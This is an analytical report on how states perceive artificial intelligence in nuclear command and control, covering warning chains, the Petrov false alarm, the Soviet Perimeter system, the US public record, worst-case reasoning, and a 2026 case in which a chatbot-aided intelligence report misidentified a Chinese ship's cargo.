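# How states and observers perceive AI in nuclear command and control

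## Nuclear command and control, and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, including the decision to use them. Nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each needs to detect an attack, inform whoever may order a response, and send the order to the people who operate the weapons. Computers have helped with these tasks since the 1950s. Artificial intelligence (AI), which in this setting mostly means software that learns patterns from data, could take on more of the work. No government has said that it lets a machine decide on nuclear use, but many officials and experts suspect that rival states are moving that way. This suspicion has effects whether or not it is true, because governments plan their own forces partly around what they believe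 about their opponents.

The United States publishes more about its arrangements than the other nuclear powers do, so the American system is the usual model for explaining how the parts fit together. US doctrine separates two terms that are often confused, as Shanahan (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's "exercise of authority and direction" over nuclear operations. It covers looking after the forces, planning their use, monitoring events abroad, deciding, and directing the forces once the president has decided. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, communication links, procedures and people that make this possible. The question of whether there is AI in nuclear command and control could therefore refer to either. Software that cleans up a radar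 signal is part of NC3 and leaves NC2 to people, but software that recommended a target list to the president would be involved in NC2 itself.

American NC3 consists of about 204 systems and subsystems, according to IST's *Q&A* (2025), an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the "always/never" rule that these systems have to satisfy. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Anything that speeds up the handling of a warning helps with "always" but may put "never" at risk, and most arguments about AI in NC3 involve that tension.

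### From the sensor to the launch crew

Launch on warning, in which a leader orders retaliation based on sensor data before any warhead has landed, leaves the least time to decide. The United States does not say whether it would do this, wait for the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack, and Hays describes the ambiguity as deliberate. An intercontinental missile takes at most about half an hour to arrive. Hays puts the likely warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for missiles fired from submarines or from within the region.

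Satellites usually give the first warning, because their infrared sensors pick up the heat of a rocket engine soon after ignition. Ground radars, in Alaska, Greenland and England among other places, detect the missile later, once it has climbed into view. American practice calls for independent sources of warning, ideally sensors that work on different physical principles, so that one fault cannot produce a convincing false alarm. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that software already does part of the detecting and tracking, and people interpret the result. AI could improve this software. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi describes two further uses: comparing the infrared signature of a suspected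 launch with those of known missiles, and monitoring the sensors for readings that point to a broken instrument.

Officers then interpret the signals. If the indications hold up, they convene a series of conference calls, each with more senior people, first to assess the threat, then to deal with an apparent attack, and finally to send out orders. The series can stop at any stage. In November 1979 a training tape produced a false picture of a Soviet attack on American warning screens, and officers ended the matter at the threat assessment conference. At this stage of the process, AI could fuse intelligence by combining satellite, radar and other reports into a single picture and flagging links that an analyst might miss. Officers could also use it to assess whether an attack is under way and what the other side intends, which is harder. Agahi points out that software able to detect a launch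 may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a genuine threat.

Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports a public debate in January 2025 about how much to trust software in nuclear command and control. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that every minute saved on number-crunching gives humans another minute to decide. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, replied that AI does badly in situations unlike its training data, and that there is no training data for nuclear war. Both have a point, because they are partly discussing different tasks. Decades of test flights and space launches have given the United States plenty of data on what a rocket plume looks like, but it has no comparable data on what a nuclear-armed opponent does in the hour before a real attack. Scharre's objection therefore applies much more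 strongly to software that interprets a crisis than to software that recognises a missile, although an attacker who jams or deceives the sensors could defeat missile-recognition software too.

Several minutes have passed by the time the president joins the call, and the crews need a few more to launch their missiles before the incoming warheads arrive. By common estimates, the president has ten minutes or less to decide. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with the war plans and secure communications, and the president carries a card with identifying codes. The plans contain prepared strikes, which US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear operations, can adapt to the crisis. AI could help draft these options, revise target lists as an enemy moves its forces, and simulate how the enemy might respond to each option. It could also recommend an option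 or, in principle, choose one itself.

If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon's command centre turns the order into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. AI could detect jamming and reroute the traffic faster than a human operator. Even this apparently clerical job carries a risk, according to Hays, because software that reconfigures the links in a crisis might cut off a key person and so shift authority unintentionally.

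Finally, the crews check the message against sealed codes. Two people must act together to launch, and no one person knows enough to do it alone. Most American weapons also carry electronic locks that open only with an authorised code. AI could help verify a message or spot tampering, but Hays observes that these locks were designed to slow things down, and a system tuned for speed would work against that purpose. Unlike bombers, which can turn back after take-off, silo-based missiles cannot be stopped once launched.

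### Three levels of AI involvement

The uses of AI along this chain differ most in how close the software comes to the decision itself, and they fall into three levels by that measure.

| Level | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI upstream of the decision | Filters sensor data, fuses intelligence, defends networks, routes messages, helps with maintenance | Interpret the warning, draw up and weigh the options, decide |
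| AI that advises the decider | Assesses whether an attack is real or what an opponent intends, drafts strike options, recommends one | Question, accept or reject the advice, and decide |
| AI that holds launch authority | Orders or triggers nuclear use with no human decision at that moment | Set the conditions beforehand, and perhaps switch the system on or off |

Message routing is only loosely "upstream", since it happens after the president has chosen, but the software there does the same kind of supporting work. The line between upstream and advisory uses is also less clear than it looks in a table. A filter that discards a radar track as space debris makes no recommendation, but the president will never hear of that track. Similarly, Shanahan's main worry is that AI in intelligence systems and conventional weapons networks may shape what leaders believe in a crisis without their knowing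 it. Isabelle Williams also writes, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), that if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the time available so much that they can't keep up without it, it is unclear how much control they have.

The best-known false alarm of the Cold War came from upstream automation whose output a person had to assess. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a Soviet warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was false. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, that the system was new and he did not fully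 trust it, and that the ground radars showed nothing. Soviet investigators blamed sunlight glinting off high clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, although popular versions of the story have him refusing to do so. His job was to report his judgement to his superiors, and a wrong one would have reached leaders who had very little time to check it.

People cite Petrov as an argument against AI in early warning, and his case partly supports them. A better filter might have recognised the glint, since Hays lists solar reflections among the false positives that AI could help to remove. But Petrov's distrust of his machine was part of what saved the situation, and an officer who had watched a system be right for ten years would have less reason to distrust it. This danger is called automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and to miss the errors that it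 does not flag. Scharre described how it could arise in a warning centre, where the staff come to trust a system that performs well through years of peace, and the system then fails in the first real crisis because the crisis is unlike any of its earlier data.

The Soviet Union also built the nearest known thing to a machine with launch authority. Perimeter, which Western writers call "Dead Hand", entered service in 1985. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a strike on Moscow killed the leadership. In a crisis the leaders could activate it, after which it looked for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If it found signs of explosions and the links were down, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting the launch order to the remaining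 missiles. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version and decided against it. On this account, people still controlled the final step, although under conditions that would have made refusal hard. Perimeter ran on fixed rules and did not use AI in the modern sense. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty, but how it works today is not public.

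A state might want to go further than that to coerce its opponents. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. This draws on an old argument in deterrence theory that an opponent may doubt a leader would carry out a suicidal threat, but has less reason to doubt it if the leader has handed the decision to a machine. The argument holds only if the opponent knows about the machine. Moscow kept Perimeter secret, which suggests that its main use was to reassure Soviet leaders that they need not fire on the first ambiguous warning. No state has announced an automated launch system to strengthen its threats.

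### The public record in 2025 and 2026

Statements about how much AI is already in American NC3 seem at first to contradict each other. IST said in July 2025 that AI has long been part of it, in the sensors and early-warning components that feed the wider system. Two months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision-making procedures. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making. He had also spoken of adopting it into "the nuclear systems architecture", with humans keeping authority throughout. Shanahan quotes part of the same testimony, but it is hard to reconcile with "no evidence".

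Much of the disagreement is about where to draw the boundaries. IST's description covers systems that feed NC3 as well as NC3 itself, and a broad definition of "AI" can include quite old technology. According to Hays, American warning radars processed their signals automatically from the start, and by the 1970s satellites were using automated recognition to pick out missile plumes from the background. An observer who counts such systems as AI will find it everywhere, far more than one who counts only recent machine learning inside the formal chain of command. The evidence best fits Hays's January 2026 description, which says that Strategic Command is exploring uses of AI and that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put it into the critical decision nodes of NC3.

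The most concrete official statement since then concerns network defence. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, written testimony to the Senate from April 2026, General Davis said that Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the country's land-based missiles and bombers, was using machine learning to detect and defend against intrusions and denial-of-service attacks (Davis, 2026). This appears in the part of the testimony on NC3, where Davis added that a human is always in control. The same pages describe new software that joins older mission-planning systems into one real-time tool, but Davis does not describe it as AI.

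Two months later, Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used AI in recent operations, most notably against Iran. Scharre and Depp say work has continued on NC3 cybersecurity, which agrees with Davis's testimony. This is an outside assessment, but Scharre knows the department well and has argued publicly against AI in nuclear warning, so he has no obvious motive to downplay the issue.

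Other AI projects are peripheral to the nuclear system. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon was seeking AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. Agahi adds that its Defense Innovation Unit wants to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Neither project is part of nuclear command, but some of the same radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, so software adopted to aim interceptors could in time affect what a president hears about an attack. An accurate headline about "AI for nuclear missiles" can also refer to a maintenance tool. TechRadar's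 *Why the US Air Force wants AI* describes a plan, reported in August 2026, for an AI interface to the Minuteman III missile's maintenance data, which are spread across some 60 disconnected systems.

Daniel Boguslaw reads the same record more darkly. In *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (The New Republic, June 2026), he draws on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to argue that the AI used against Iran is on its way to the nuclear arsenal. He is concerned about "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy missile before it leaves the ground, by sabotage, cyberattack or a pre-emptive strike. AI that predicts launches and finds launchers for this purpose would act before any American nuclear decision and would have no launch authority. It could still be dangerous because, as Shanahan warns, a state that fears losing its mobile missiles or submarines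 has more reason to strike first.

The confirmed US uses of AI are all upstream of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI that advises the decision-maker is a stated ambition, but there is no public evidence that a president's nuclear advisers rely on it now, and nothing in the public record suggests that AI has launch authority. That record has large gaps. Hays notes that even the US rules for certifying a system as fit for nuclear command are classified. A lack of public information about a particular use is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist.

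### What outsiders can and cannot see

The public record on the other eight nuclear-armed states is nearly empty. None of them gives its legislature the kind of detailed public testimony on NC3 that American commanders give Congress every year. IST says there is little understanding of exactly how America's adversaries are integrating AI. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that pledge concerns launch authority and doesn't cover the software that sorts radar data. Shanahan's "no evidence" covers these countries too, but in their case it mostly reflects how little outsiders can observe.

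Observation is even harder when conventional and nuclear forces share sensors, networks or bases, which is known as entanglement. The American satellites that would carry a nuclear launch order mostly carry conventional military traffic, and Shanahan thinks the two kinds of systems are even less clearly separated in some other nuclear-armed states. A foreign analyst who learns that a military has put AI into a shared network cannot reliably tell whether the software affects the nuclear side.

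In those conditions, states can easily misperceive one another, forming mistaken beliefs about each other's capabilities, practices or intentions. A government may mistake a maintenance database for an automated launch system, or miss a real change because official language sounds reassuring. Shanahan writes that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command, or considering loosening human oversight, could be destabilising.

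States and experts can compare such beliefs in three kinds of talks. Track one is between officials, who can commit their governments and so tend to speak guardedly. Track 1.5 brings officials together with unofficial experts. Track two is only for unofficial experts, who can speak more freely but cannot make commitments, though some have influence with their governments. Shanahan wants AI in nuclear command discussed in all three.

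## The inference from conventional military AI to nuclear AI

Outsiders who cannot see into a state's nuclear command often reason from what they can see, which is the AI that its armed forces use in ordinary operations. They rarely set the reasoning out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The state uses AI in conventional targeting and intelligence.
2. The same organisations, suppliers and networks serve its nuclear forces.
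3. The same pressure for speed applies to nuclear decisions.
4. Secrecy prevents outsiders from ruling out that the AI has spread.
5. So AI is, or soon will be, part of the state's nuclear decisions.

All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false, so the premises can support the conclusion but not prove it. How strongly they support it depends partly on what counts as being "part of" a nuclear decision. The phrase would cover both a program that sorts satellite images for an intelligence analyst and one that orders a launch, but the premises support the conclusion far more strongly for the image sorter.

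### AI in conventional forces

Nobody disputes that American conventional forces use AI. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its combat forces, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the data company Palantir became its main industrial partner soon after Google withdrew in 2018. Vincent (2025) reported that Maven had more than 20,000 active users in May 2025, over twice as many as in January. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of war made the Maven Smart System a core programme with long-term funding, according to Militarnyi's *US Selects Palantir's Maven AI System for Operations Planning*, which relays a Reuters report.

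Observers can learn little about any one military from this premise, because it is true of so many. Palantir has also signed a deal to supply a version of Maven to NATO, and most NATO members have no nuclear weapons. An observer who learns that a military uses AI for targeting can mainly conclude that it is modern and well funded.

### Entanglement and the example of JADC2

The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that conventional and nuclear forces share organisations, suppliers and networks. The best-documented support for this claim is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a Pentagon effort to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services so that, for instance, a fighter jet can pass data to an army unit. The Pentagon now calls it Combined JADC2 (CJADC2).

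Senior officers have said openly that JADC2 overlaps with nuclear command. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command who was then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called JADC2 and NC3 "intertwined" in Breaking Defense's *Nuclear C3 Goes All Domain* (2020). He said that NC3 would operate in significant elements of JADC2, but also in separate systems because of the unique nature of the nuclear business. Admiral Charles Richard, his successor at Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2022 that part of the JADC2 work was for nuclear command. C4ISRNET (2022) quotes Richard on keeping conventional and nuclear command apart: "We never have, and we will never be able to achieve that."

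Planning documents and equipment support this. Slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, describe a study to which the Air Force's JADC2 and NC3 teams both contributed. It aimed to give the United States the means to command nuclear and non-nuclear operations together, which it lacks. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversees nuclear integration for the Air Force, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can JADC2 Help the Air Force Build a New Nuclear Command* that the new NC3 can benefit from the JADC2 work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has sought to use commercial systems in future NC3. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) notes that the warning network monitors for conventional as well as nuclear missile launches.

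Maven's place in CJADC2 does not show that it will be used in nuclear command. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) announced the purchase of the Maven Smart System under the heading of CJADC2, and Hyten said that NC3 would operate in elements of JADC2. But JADC2 is a collection of many programmes, and the elements that NC3 relies on need not be the ones that contain the AI. For example, two users can share a satellite link without sharing any of the software at either end. Hays writes that CJADC2 is focused on conventional operations, and that the Air Force has not formally brought its own AI-driven battle management system into nuclear operations. Hays also thinks the tools are directly relevant to modernising NC3, so that may change.

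Foreign observers are likely to underestimate such gaps. Johnson (2023) writes in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that leaders tend to see their adversaries as more centralised and coordinated than they are. From abroad, Maven, JADC2 and a new generation of warning satellites can look like a single plan. Cortino and Murphy instead describe a patchwork that grew over decades, in which unclear and divided responsibilities among commands and services have slowed modernisation; a tool does not spread through such an organisation unless somebody pushes for its adoption.

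Shared suppliers are weaker evidence than shared networks, because a company can sell to one customer without selling to the next. Even so, a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic shows how discussion of a supplier can shift from conventional to nuclear AI. During the dispute, which was about the terms on which the military could use the company's models, a Pentagon official asked whether the models could help if an intercontinental missile were on its way to the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the two sides gave starkly different accounts of the discussion. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, described a similar exchange in December about hypersonic missiles. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* makes clear that the question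 was about missile defence, but a hurried reader could easily take it for a plan to put a chatbot in the launch process.

### Speed and secrecy

One argument for the inference is that a common pressure for speed drives both conventional and nuclear uses of AI. If AI makes conventional war faster, a government may fear losing before it has time to make a considered decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, or pre-delegate authority by permitting subordinates in advance to fire. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) sets out this argument before questioning it. Both launch on warning and pre-delegation would make software that saves a few minutes much more attractive.

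Speed matters less, however, to a state whose weapons can survive an attack. An artillery battery that is slow to fire may be destroyed first, but a government with missile submarines at sea can absorb a strike and still retaliate. Horowitz treats a state's confidence in this ability, called a second-strike capability, as the main influence on how much risk it will take with nuclear AI. By this reasoning, the United States has little need to risk using unreliable software, while North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted. Horowitz also suggests a motive unrelated to speed, which is that autocrats who distrust their officers may want fewer people between themselves and the weapons.

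The pressure for speed in conventional war therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to nuclear war. It varies with how secure the particular state feels, and that may depend on its rivals' conventional AI as well as its own. Drones, sensors and software that track mobile missile launchers could weaken a state's confidence that its forces would survive. Horowitz doubts that such forces will be easy to target, since the launchers would have moved by the time the strike arrived, and tracking submarines would take a vast number of sensors and better batteries as well as better AI. But a government that fears for its missiles may act before it is clear whether the technology works.

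Secrecy hides evidence that might have made nuclear AI look less likely, but it does not make nuclear AI any more likely. Outsiders cannot rule out many things about nuclear command, and nobody concludes that all of them are true. Still, an observer with no direct evidence has to start from something, and a state's conventional practice is a reasonable place to start, because a military that has automated its intelligence work has the engineers, data and contracts to try the same elsewhere. This supports a moderate initial estimate, well short of "is, or soon will be". More openness might not resolve the doubt because, as Horowitz notes, outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is.

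### The caution of nuclear organisations

The most serious objection to the whole inference is that nuclear organisations do not adopt technology the way other military organisations do. Horowitz argues that militaries want their weapons to work and to stay under their control, and that both desires are strongest where a mistake would be catastrophic. Militaries also test what they buy, and the difficulty of fully validating AI in critical systems is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military.

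The US Air Force had flown armed drones for well over a decade when it was developing the B-21 bomber, which can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and it could have pursued an uncrewed version. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said the plan was for a crewed aircraft, and that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly because of the nuclear mission. An observer in 2015 who inferred from the use of drones in conventional war that American nuclear bombers would be uncrewed would have been wrong. Russia is an exception. In 2018 President Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, which Horowitz calls "admittedly a large caveat".

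Caution of this kind can last a long time. Some systems at an American missile test site still relied on 3.5-inch floppy disks when Breaking Defense's reporters visited around 2020. But old equipment protects against AI only until somebody replaces it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Pentagon would spend $154 billion sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 to 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. New systems will probably depend heavily on software, as Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues expected in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), and they may be more closely tied to conventional networks than the old ones.

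Attitudes can also change. Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise in which players made decisions using advice from humans and machines, and the players put more confidence in the humans. That supports the objection, but the researchers left the size of the gap for further study and suspected that familiarity might close it. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much during the early hype, too little after the first disappointments, and more accurately once they have experience with it. If that is right, the caution of nuclear organisations is least reliable when enthusiasm for AI exceeds what it can do.

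A related objection is that nuclear systems must pass their own certification. Richard told the Senate that certain portions of nuclear command must meet a higher standard than regular command and control, so success in a conventional campaign does not by itself qualify a targeting tool for nuclear use. Congress also stated as policy in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action.

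Certification is a strong barrier to putting AI in the systems it covers, but the information that shapes a nuclear decision comes from a much wider range of sources. According to Cortino and Murphy, the Pentagon includes sensor data, assessments by field commanders, classified intelligence and open sources in "situation monitoring", one of the five functions of NC3. Shanahan's worry about AI in conventional and intelligence systems applies here, since an assessment drawn up with Maven could reach a president even if no one had put AI into a certified nuclear system. This is the best reply to the objection, and it doesn't depend on officials being reckless or lying.

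### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The inference from conventional practice is good for AI used upstream of the decision. The tasks are similar, since picking out a missile launcher in a satellite image is much the same job whatever warhead the missile carries. Conventional and nuclear forces also share some sensors and networks. Leaders don't have to give up any authority, and information can pass between conventional and nuclear systems without a formal decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* predicts that AI will arrive first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools, which fits this argument.

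The inference is less convincing for AI that advises the decider. Commanders who plan conventional strikes with AI may come to expect similar help with nuclear options, and the skills would transfer. But somebody would have to choose to build and certify the tool, and a leader would then have to listen to its advice. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, quoted in Futurism, asked "to what extent will AI impact that human decision-making?", and news of a targeting system abroad does not settle that question.

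The inference from conventional to nuclear AI almost fails for launch authority. Conventional AI helps commanders find and strike more targets, whereas handing a nuclear launch decision to AI would take away the control that leaders most want to keep. The satellites, contractors and data standards that conventional and nuclear systems share have no bearing on whether a leader would agree to that. Johnson described a consensus among nuclear-armed states in 2023 that the danger of an accidental exchange outweighs any benefit from automating retaliation. That consensus could break, and Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework requires these states to keep a human in the loop. For an observer who suspects a state is automating its launch decision, evidence about whether it fears a surprise attack on its leadership is more useful than the number of drones it flies, which is almost irrelevant.

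### How far one report should move an estimate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has integrated AI into its nuclear decisions, and then reads that the state is using AI to choose conventional targets. If the state has nuclear AI, the chance of such a report is 95%, because a military that has gone that far will almost certainly use AI in conventional war too. If the state does not have nuclear AI, the chance is still 80%, because most advanced militaries use AI for targeting. The report should therefore raise the observer's estimate only from 10% to about 12%.

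In a hypothetical group of 1,000 states, 100 have nuclear AI. Reports appear on 95 of those 100 and on 720 of the other 900. Of the 815 states with reports, only 95, or about 12%, have nuclear AI. Reports about a state should therefore raise the observer's estimate of the probability that it has nuclear AI from 10% to about 12%.

An alarmed observer might start from the same 10% but judge the report to be five times as likely if the state has nuclear AI as if it does not. The table compares the two observers, and all its figures are invented.

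| | Careful observer | Alarmed observer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports among the 100 states with nuclear AI | 95 (95%) | 95 (95%) |
| Reports among the 900 states without it | 720 (80%) | 171 (19%) |
| Chance of nuclear AI, given a report | 95 of 815, about 12% | 95 of 266, about 36% |

The two observers have read the same report and agree that such a report would probably appear if there were nuclear AI. They differ only over how often such reports appear when there is no nuclear AI, a question people tend to forget to ask. To explain why people might get this wrong, Johnson quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who says that a decision-maker who already thinks another country is hostile will read ambiguous information as confirming that hostility.

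Repeated coverage makes the error worse. If the alarmed observer reads a second article about the same targeting program and counts it as new, equally strong evidence, the estimate rises from 36% to about 74%, although nothing new has happened.

A factor of five would suit some reports, such as one that the software was running in the state's nuclear operations centre, which would be much harder to explain without nuclear integration. Entanglement can make an ordinary report somewhat stronger evidence. AI on a network that also carries nuclear warnings is better evidence than AI on an isolated army system, although it is still not evidence of AI in the decision itself. If years went by with no sign of AI anywhere in the state's conventional forces, the careful observer's estimate should fall from 10% to below 3%, since a state with nuclear AI would be very unlikely to leave its conventional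 forces without any.

### Worst-case planning and the security dilemma

A government can act on a possibility it thinks unlikely, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an opponent's nuclear AI would do 20 units of harm to an unprepared state, and that a precaution would prevent all of it but do 1 unit of harm itself. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of nuclear AI is above 5%, so both the careful observer, at 12%, and the alarmed one, at 36%, should take it. Such precautions might include asking the opponent for an explanation or training warning crews to expect odd behaviour from its systems.

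The inflated estimate becomes harmful when the precaution has a large downside. If the downside is 5 units, the precaution is worth taking only when the probability is above 25%, so the alarmed observer takes it where the careful one would hold back. Some of the largest downsides come from changing a state's own nuclear posture, such as by automating its warning system to keep up or moving to launch on warning. The full downside is also hard to estimate beforehand, because it depends partly on how the opponent reacts.

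Worst-case reasoning can feed a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. Suppose state A wrongly believes that state B is automating its nuclear warning and planning. A automates its own so as not to be slower. B's analysts correctly conclude that A is automating, and B follows. A now has good evidence that B is automating and takes it as proof that its original belief was right, when in fact B was reacting to A. This can happen even if neither government wants an advantage, because each expects the other to seek one.

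If both sides also adopt faster launch procedures, the dilemma becomes more dangerous. The economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side becomes more likely to strike because it fears that the other will. Automation could strengthen this fear by leaving less time to discover that it is mistaken.

There are signs of the attitudes that would drive such a cycle. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, planning, and command and control "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. Correll also called for AI to preserve human judgement and reduce the risk of miscalculation, but foreign planners are likely to remember the word "existential". Participants in research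 by Wehsener and colleagues worried about first-mover advantage and a race to the bottom. Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that the pursuit of military AI is already intensifying the security dilemma, because each side fears falling behind.

Zatsepina's analysis is conceptual, however, and makes no empirical claim about what Russia, its main case, has put into its nuclear systems. Horowitz likewise says that evidence on how militaries will bring AI into nuclear systems is "nascent", at best. The cycle is plausible but has no documented nuclear case, and it could stop at several points. A state that trusts its second-strike forces can let a rival automate without copying it. It may even have reason to do the opposite. If it thinks the rival has put error-prone software into its warning system, it should avoid giving that software anything ambiguous to detect, and would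 do better to announce its missile tests well in advance and keep its own decisions slow.

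## Reports of AI in recent wars and the nuclear fears they raised

Three stories from the wars in Gaza and Iran have influenced the debate about AI and nuclear weapons: a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, an American missile strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, and an Israeli targeting system called Lavender. The journalist Joshua Keating uses all three in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) to argue that a human in the loop is less of a safeguard than most people assume. How well the stories support his argument depends on what the AI did in each case, which the coverage often left unclear and sometimes got wrong.

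### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated across the US military. According to the report, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN made the episode public on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

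Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the central passage of CNN's report, which relied on four anonymous sources. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and another source said that military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked harder at the intelligence and found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

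According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the analyst used AI twice. The analyst first queried the chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot produced its answer about the cargo by combining public information with classified intercepts. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. This second step may have done as much harm as the original mistake, because officers who would have doubted a chatbot's answer had less reason to doubt a report that looked like any other.

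A chatbot is now an ordinary tool for such an analyst. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to give its three million staff access to leading models at all classification levels, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Schuler adds that different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

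The evidence for the core of the story is fairly good, since four people described it and at least two supported each of the most dramatic details. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report. The story's best-known line, that the false report "almost started a war", has much weaker support because it is one source's opinion and depends on a guess about what China would have done.

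In 1993, without AI and in peacetime, the United States wrongly accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a stand-off of several weeks, an inspection in a Saudi port found none, and the accusation led to a diplomatic quarrel. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, but nuclear weapons would have become relevant only if Beijing had retaliated and both governments had kept escalating.

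The story changed as other outlets retold it. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the analyst discovered the problem, whereas in CNN's account other officials did. The difference matters because people worry about analysts passing on a chatbot's work unchecked, and the Post's version makes the analyst the safeguard against that. Slashdot's headline stated as fact one source's opinion that the military had almost started a war. Readers may also misread the word "nuclear", which refers to the supposed cargo. The episode had no connection with nuclear command.

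The Chinese reaction was restrained. Two days after CNN's story, the state-run Global Times published *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), which quoted two experts but no officials. Shen Yi of Fudan University said that crisis management requires practical cooperation on AI safety, which need not involve sharing algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, recommended the long-standing intelligence practice of checking information against several sources. Neither expert accused the United States of automating its nuclear forces. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September for talks expected to cover AI, which may help explain the mild tone.

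Feng also noted that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, which most retellings left out. The answer affects what the incident implies for other parts of the US military, since a fault in an official classified system could recur wherever the military has installed it.

### Maven and the Minab school

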